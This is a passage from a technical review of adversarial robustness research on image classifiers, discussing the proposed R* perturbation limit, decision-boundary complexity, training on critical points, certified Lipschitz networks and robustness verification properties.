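This result is compatible with the ACCV paper because the two concern different numbers. The argument about R* concerns the smallest number of pieces that a robust classifier needs, whereas Piwek and colleagues counted the pieces that trained networks use. An ordinary network may use 377 pieces for a task that needs far fewer, and robust training can reduce the excess while raising the minimum. Piwek and colleagues also did not compute R* for their data, so their perturbations may have been too small to require extra pieces.

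Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, give another reason to distinguish the two numbers. They prove that a network needs enough units to represent a function with many flat pieces along a line. Yet when they made the task harder by using random labels and more examples, the trained networks divided the input space into fewer flat regions. In the hardest cases, the networks also failed to form a useful boundary. A low region count can therefore mean either that the task is easy or that the network failed at it. This count covers regions of the whole function, and Piwek and colleagues found that it changes largely independently of the number of boundary pieces.

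Theory supports the general idea of the ACCV paper. Schmidt et al. and Nakkiran were among those who had earlier suspected that robust classifiers must be more complex. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise Nakkiran's argument, which concerns linear classifiers on one artificial problem. For these classifiers, the error rate under attack plus some power of the ordinary error rate is at least 1, so a linear classifier with almost no ordinary errors fails on almost every input under attack. Nakkiran attributed this failure to the restriction to simple classifiers rather than to robust training itself.

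Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give a more general result. They measure the perturbation size as a fraction ρ of 0.5R and ask how large a ReLU network must be to give the right label throughout every training ball. For some datasets with more examples than coordinates, the first hidden layer needs at least ρ²d units. With d = 3,072 coordinates and ρ = 0.5, that is 768 units. Each unit in that layer adds one hyperplane along which the network's function can bend.

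For very small ρ, the network needs no more parameters than one that fits only the examples, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof covers ρ up to 1/(5N√d), which is less than one ten-millionth for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. These bounds cover the hardest possible datasets, so photographs may need far fewer parameters. The bounds change gradually with ρ and contain no threshold like R*.

### Length and smoothness

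Other researchers describe the boundary by its length or curvature, and by these measures robust training makes it simpler. In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026) split the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within δ of the boundary. A long boundary running through dense data has many such inputs near it, so minimising the total penalises length (or area, in higher dimensions). Morris and colleagues cite a proof that, as δ shrinks to zero, robust training selects a boundary of minimal length among those with the lowest possible error.

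Smoothness has been harder to measure in real networks. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed curvature at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both between pairs of test images and between an image and its adversarial examples. It also moved the boundary further from the images. The training method mattered more than the architecture or the test accuracy.

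None of this determines how many pieces the boundary has. A square with sides of 1 has four pieces and a perimeter of 4. A regular 100-sided polygon inscribed in a circle of diameter 1 has 100 pieces, but its perimeter is about 3.14 and it bends only slightly at each corner. Robust training could likewise shorten and smooth a boundary while adding pieces to it.

The size of the perturbation probably matters as well. The result on minimal length concerns δ close to zero, and Piwek and colleagues set δ on the spirals to roughly the margin between the classes. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, used perturbations large enough to push some examples across the boundary between two clusters. Adversarial training then produced a visibly more irregular boundary, though they judged this from plots. All these results are consistent with robust training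 simplifying the boundary at small δ and complicating it at large δ. Testing this would require counting pieces in the same networks as δ passes through 0.5r′ and r′, which none of these studies did.

### From a more complex boundary to more data

The thirteen networks and the geometry of R* support the claim that robust training requires a more complex boundary. The claim that learning such a boundary takes more examples still depends on the AAAI paper and the older theoretical bounds.

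Even if both claims are true, the effect could be small, because R* is only the value at which a single example forces a bend in the boundary. On CIFAR-10, raising δ to 0.5R adds only the 132 globally critical points, although the exact threshold of 0.5r′ would add more. The AAAI paper measured the penalty for extra segments on staircases in a plane, and nobody has measured the penalty for one more piece in 3,072 dimensions.

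Robust training can also need more data for reasons unrelated to the number of pieces. Bhattacharjee and others, for example, proved their bound for classes that a single hyperplane separates. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model each class as a manifold and require the right label everywhere within δ of it. Balls around the training examples cover only part of that region. Their paper, *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proves that in some simple settings, an algorithm guaranteed to be right only inside the balls needs many more examples than a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest training example. The extra examples are needed to cover the gaps between the balls.

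## How large a perturbation a robustness guarantee can cover

Kienitz and colleagues propose R* as an upper limit on the perturbation size because larger sizes can require a hull point x̄′ to have the same label as x′ even though x̄′ shows the other class or nothing recognisable. They count both cases as label noise, which earlier work had found to harm robustness.

Since most of the globally critical points in CIFAR-10 are blurs, training with δ at or above R* would make a network label some blurs "ship" or "deer" as if they were clear pictures. If this is right, the sensible limit on δ is probably somewhat below R*, because the object in a picture fades gradually on the way to x̄′.

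Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, had put the limit at half the distance between classes, which corresponds to 0.5R. They proved that if the classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes up to r. It measures the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest. An input moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays the same. They concluded that robust training loses accuracy because of the training methods, not because accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Their theorem does not address whether the points between two classes should have the labels they are given, which is the concern behind R*.

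### R* and 0.5R for four datasets

These are the ℓ2 values for pixel brightness between 0 and 1. A pair is one training example together with one other class.

| Dataset | R* | 0.5R | Globally critical pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.255 | 0.788 | 2,501 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.578 | 1.375 | 132 | 0.03% |
| FASHION | 0.906 | 0.799 | 0 | 0% |
| MNIST | 1.654 | 1.199 | 0 | 0% |

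On FASHION and MNIST, R* is larger than 0.5R, so 0.5R remains the limit. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, R* is less than half of 0.5R.

Another table in the ACCV paper gives SVHN an R* of 0.525 and a 0.5R of 1.003. Kienitz and colleagues do not explain the difference. In the main text they mention removing two mislabelled SVHN images, but in the supplement they list three. A mislabelled image can lie very close to images of its true class, so leaving one in could shrink both distances. If that explains the difference, a single image out of about 73,000 halved R*.

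Any minimum over a whole dataset has this weakness. R* also depends on how the images are prepared. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 34 pixels a side adds no information, yet it lowered R* to 0.497 and raised the number of globally critical pairs from 132 to 283.

### Training on the critical points

Kienitz and colleagues tested whether critical points do harm by adding them to the training data of a small convolutional network. The 132 globally critical points made no measurable difference among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then mixed the 132 points with small random samples of ordinary images to increase the critical points' share of the data. As that share grew, test accuracy fell, but accuracy rose under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes the pixels in a single step.

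They also added the 26,608 locally critical points to the full training set. These points lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they had the original label, that of x′, and raised it when they had the label of the neighbours. On SVHN, test accuracy fell with either label, and on FASHION the 811 locally critical points made no difference.

Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were mixed. With the original label, accuracy rose under all four kinds of noise, including from 0.521 to 0.600 under Gaussian noise. It fell for five of the seven other corruptions, including defocus and fog, but rose from 0.324 to 0.423 for Gaussian blur, which is unsurprising if the added points are themselves blurred.

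According to the abstract, perturbation sizes of R* or more lead to "reduced robustness and generalization performance". The fall in test accuracy supports the claim about generalization, but the gains under noise and FGSM are hard to reconcile with the claim about robustness. Kienitz and colleagues suggest that the added points may flatten the loss around the training images or distort the gradients that an attack follows, either of which can protect against small changes. Distorted gradients could explain the gain under FGSM, but not the gain under Gaussian noise, which doesn't use gradients.

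More importantly, they did not adversarially train any network above R*. At 0.5R, adversarial training brings only 132 of the 26,608 locally critical points into range. The others come into range only if each example has its own radius, half the distance to its nearest neighbour of another class. The points that the training attack finds may also not be near a hull. A direct test would be to train the same network at several perturbation sizes on either side of 0.578 and check whether accuracy drops faster above that value.

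### Is R* a limit?

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, is robust well beyond R* on the training data. Hagai and Weiss (2024) prove in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* that it correctly classifies every point in the ball around each training example, as long as the radius is below 0.5R. For CIFAR-10, this covers any δ below 1.375, which is more than twice R*. The labels that robust training requires between R* and 0.5R are therefore consistent with one another, even if some are not sensible.

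The nearest-neighbour classifier performs much worse on new images. Hagai and Weiss tested it on 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10. It classified 75% of unaltered test images correctly, and 53% when an attacker could make changes of up to 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm. Adversarially trained networks, with settings tuned for each problem, classified 93% of unaltered images correctly and 28% under the same attack. Those networks had been trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and against such changes they were more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifier, at 73% compared with 59%.

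Neural networks can also fit large balls around their training examples. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of about 8/255. Under attack, it correctly classified about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Globally critical points affect at most 132 of the 50,000 training images, so they can hardly explain such a large generalisation gap.

Hagai and Weiss also looked at images within 1.74 of the originals and judged that the category had not changed. The blurs that Kienitz and colleagues found at shorter distances come from unusual pictures, so the two results need not conflict. All the globally critical points in CIFAR-10 belong to airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships. For birds and ships, more than 40% of the neighbours are airplanes, perhaps because these pictures share plain blue or grey backgrounds. A small change that would not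 erase a red lorry might erase a faint bird against a grey sky.

Kienitz and colleagues conclude that the radius should depend on the class, and note that some recent methods already choose a radius for each image. Varying the radius seems a better use of their geometric results than a single cap, which would restrict training on almost every image for the sake of a few.

### Converting R* to the ℓ∞ norm

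Much robust training uses ℓ∞ perturbation sizes such as 8/255. If an attacker changes k coordinates by ε each, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√k, so the attacker must change more than (R*/ε)² coordinates to exceed R*. For CIFAR-10, Kienitz and colleagues calculate this threshold as 340 coordinates at ε = 8/255 and 1,360 at ε = 4/255. Since a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, they conclude that changes of 4/255 cannot exceed R*.

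That conclusion is mistaken, because they computed R* over 3,072 coordinates, three for each pixel. That is enough coordinates for the 1,360 changes, and changing every coordinate by 4/255 gives a length of 0.87. The largest ℓ∞ size at which the length always stays below R* is about 2.7/255. At 8/255 the length can reach 1.74, three times R*.

However, a perturbation longer than R* does not necessarily move towards a hull. The ℓ∞ ball of size 8/255 around x′ contains x̄′ only if no coordinate of x̄′ differs from x′ by more than 8/255, and Kienitz and colleagues do not report those differences. They could have computed the ℓ∞ distance to the hull directly by linear programming. Yang and colleagues did measure the distance between classes in the ℓ∞ norm. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so the balls around them do not meet until δ reaches about 27/255.

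Standard tests in the ℓ2 norm already stay within the cap. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.5, just under R*. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a network that classifies 95.51% of unaltered images correctly and 87.28% under attacks of that size.

### Attacked images that people misjudge

The best evidence that standard perturbation sizes produce images without a valid label comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which did not use R*. In it, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 500 million mostly synthetic images, and it reached 73.71% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that this network still ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

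Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Of these, 39% looked like an object of another class, and the rest showed nothing clear. The team estimated human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly. Their extrapolation from networks of different sizes also levelled off near 90%.

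This supports the idea behind R* that a ball of fixed size can contain images for which the original label is no longer correct. But it suggests that R* is a poor way of finding them. Invalid images arose from 7% of the test images, whereas fewer than 0.3% of the training images have a globally critical point. The larger perturbation size may explain part of the difference. An attack on a robust network can also add features of another class without bringing the image close to an average of real photographs.

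Three raters from the research team are a small sample, and they also misjudged some of the unaltered images. Even if all 727 images are invalid, they make up little more than a quarter of the network's failures, and excluding them raises its accuracy only to 79.49%.

### What a certificate covers

Some networks now come with a proof of their robustness. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this yields a robustness guarantee from a single run of the network. In the ℓ2 norm, the label cannot change within a distance of

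(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

With L = 1 and a gap of 0.8 between the two scores, the guaranteed radius is 0.57, almost exactly R* for CIFAR-10.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to set new records for certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which its prediction is provably stable under perturbations up to a given size. The usual ℓ2 perturbation sizes for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.42). These are all below R*, so the cap does not yet constrain certified networks.

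Certified accuracy still assumes that every image in the ball deserves the same label as the one at its centre.

### Choosing the property to verify

Komendantskaya examined this assumption from the side of verification, in work without Kienitz. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, later a paper at the CAV verification conference in 2022, compared several definitions of robustness. For a training input x̂ with label y, and every x within δ of it, the main ones are:

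- **Classification robustness:** the network's highest score at x is for y.
- **Standard robustness:** the network's output at x differs from its output at x̂ by at most a fixed tolerance.
- **Lipschitz robustness:** that difference is at most L times the distance between x and x̂.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with a tolerance of Lδ, but neither is directly comparable with classification robustness. Suppose a network gives an untidy digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change to the input lowers this to 49%, the label may flip to 9, which violates classification robustness even though the output has barely changed. If the small change instead raises the chance to 91%, the label stays the same, but standard robustness can rule out such a large change in the output.

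Casadio and colleagues warn that classification robustness may produce a "logically inconsistent specification" when training inputs lie close to a true class boundary. In the terms of the ACCV paper, the requirements contradict each other only once δ reaches 0.5R, but some of them may be wrong from R* onwards. Standard and Lipschitz robustness avoid much of this problem because they allow the scores to shift gradually between x′ and x̄′ and the label to change on the way.

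The choice of definition made a large difference to what a verifier could prove. Casadio and colleagues trained networks with 30 hidden units on FASHION and on German traffic signs, and used the verifier Marabou to check 200 test images from each at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. These are the shares of images for which each property held:

| Property | FASHION, ordinary training | FASHION, Lipschitz training | Traffic signs, ordinary training | Traffic signs, Lipschitz training |
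|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5% | 34% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Standard robustness | 0.5% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training for the Lipschitz property greatly improved results on the other two properties, even though no network satisfied the Lipschitz property itself on any image. The 100% figure allows a tolerance of 10 on scores that run from −100 to 100. Changes within that tolerance can allow the label to change, so only 34% of the FASHION images are guaranteed to keep the same label.

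### Regions shaped by the data

Another way to avoid unsuitable balls is to verify regions of a different shape. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verifiers rely on small regions around the training inputs because nobody has an exact description of the inputs a network will receive in use.

In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar, Komendantskaya and colleagues tried to fit the regions to the data. They worked with networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector. Small balls around these vectors are easy to verify but contain hardly any other sentences, and enlarging them to include more makes verification harder.

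Casadio and colleagues therefore generated rephrasings of each sentence, turned them into vectors, and enclosed the group in a box with a different length in each direction. They also rotated the box to fit the group more tightly. The convex hull of the rephrasings would be the ideal shape, but finding it in so many dimensions takes too much computation. R* needs only the nearest point of a hull, which takes much less computation to find. The boxes were easier to verify than balls and captured more new rephrasings. By comparing volumes, they traced the improvement partly to the size of the boxes and partly to their shape. Networks trained adversarially inside the boxes were easier to verify than those trained adversarially inside balls.

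Label noise can still occur in a box. A language model rephrased one test sentence, a question about whether the user is talking to a human, as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which means something different. If a box contains both sentences, a successful proof guarantees the wrong label for the second. Casadio and colleagues propose measuring how often this happens and reporting it alongside the share of regions verified.
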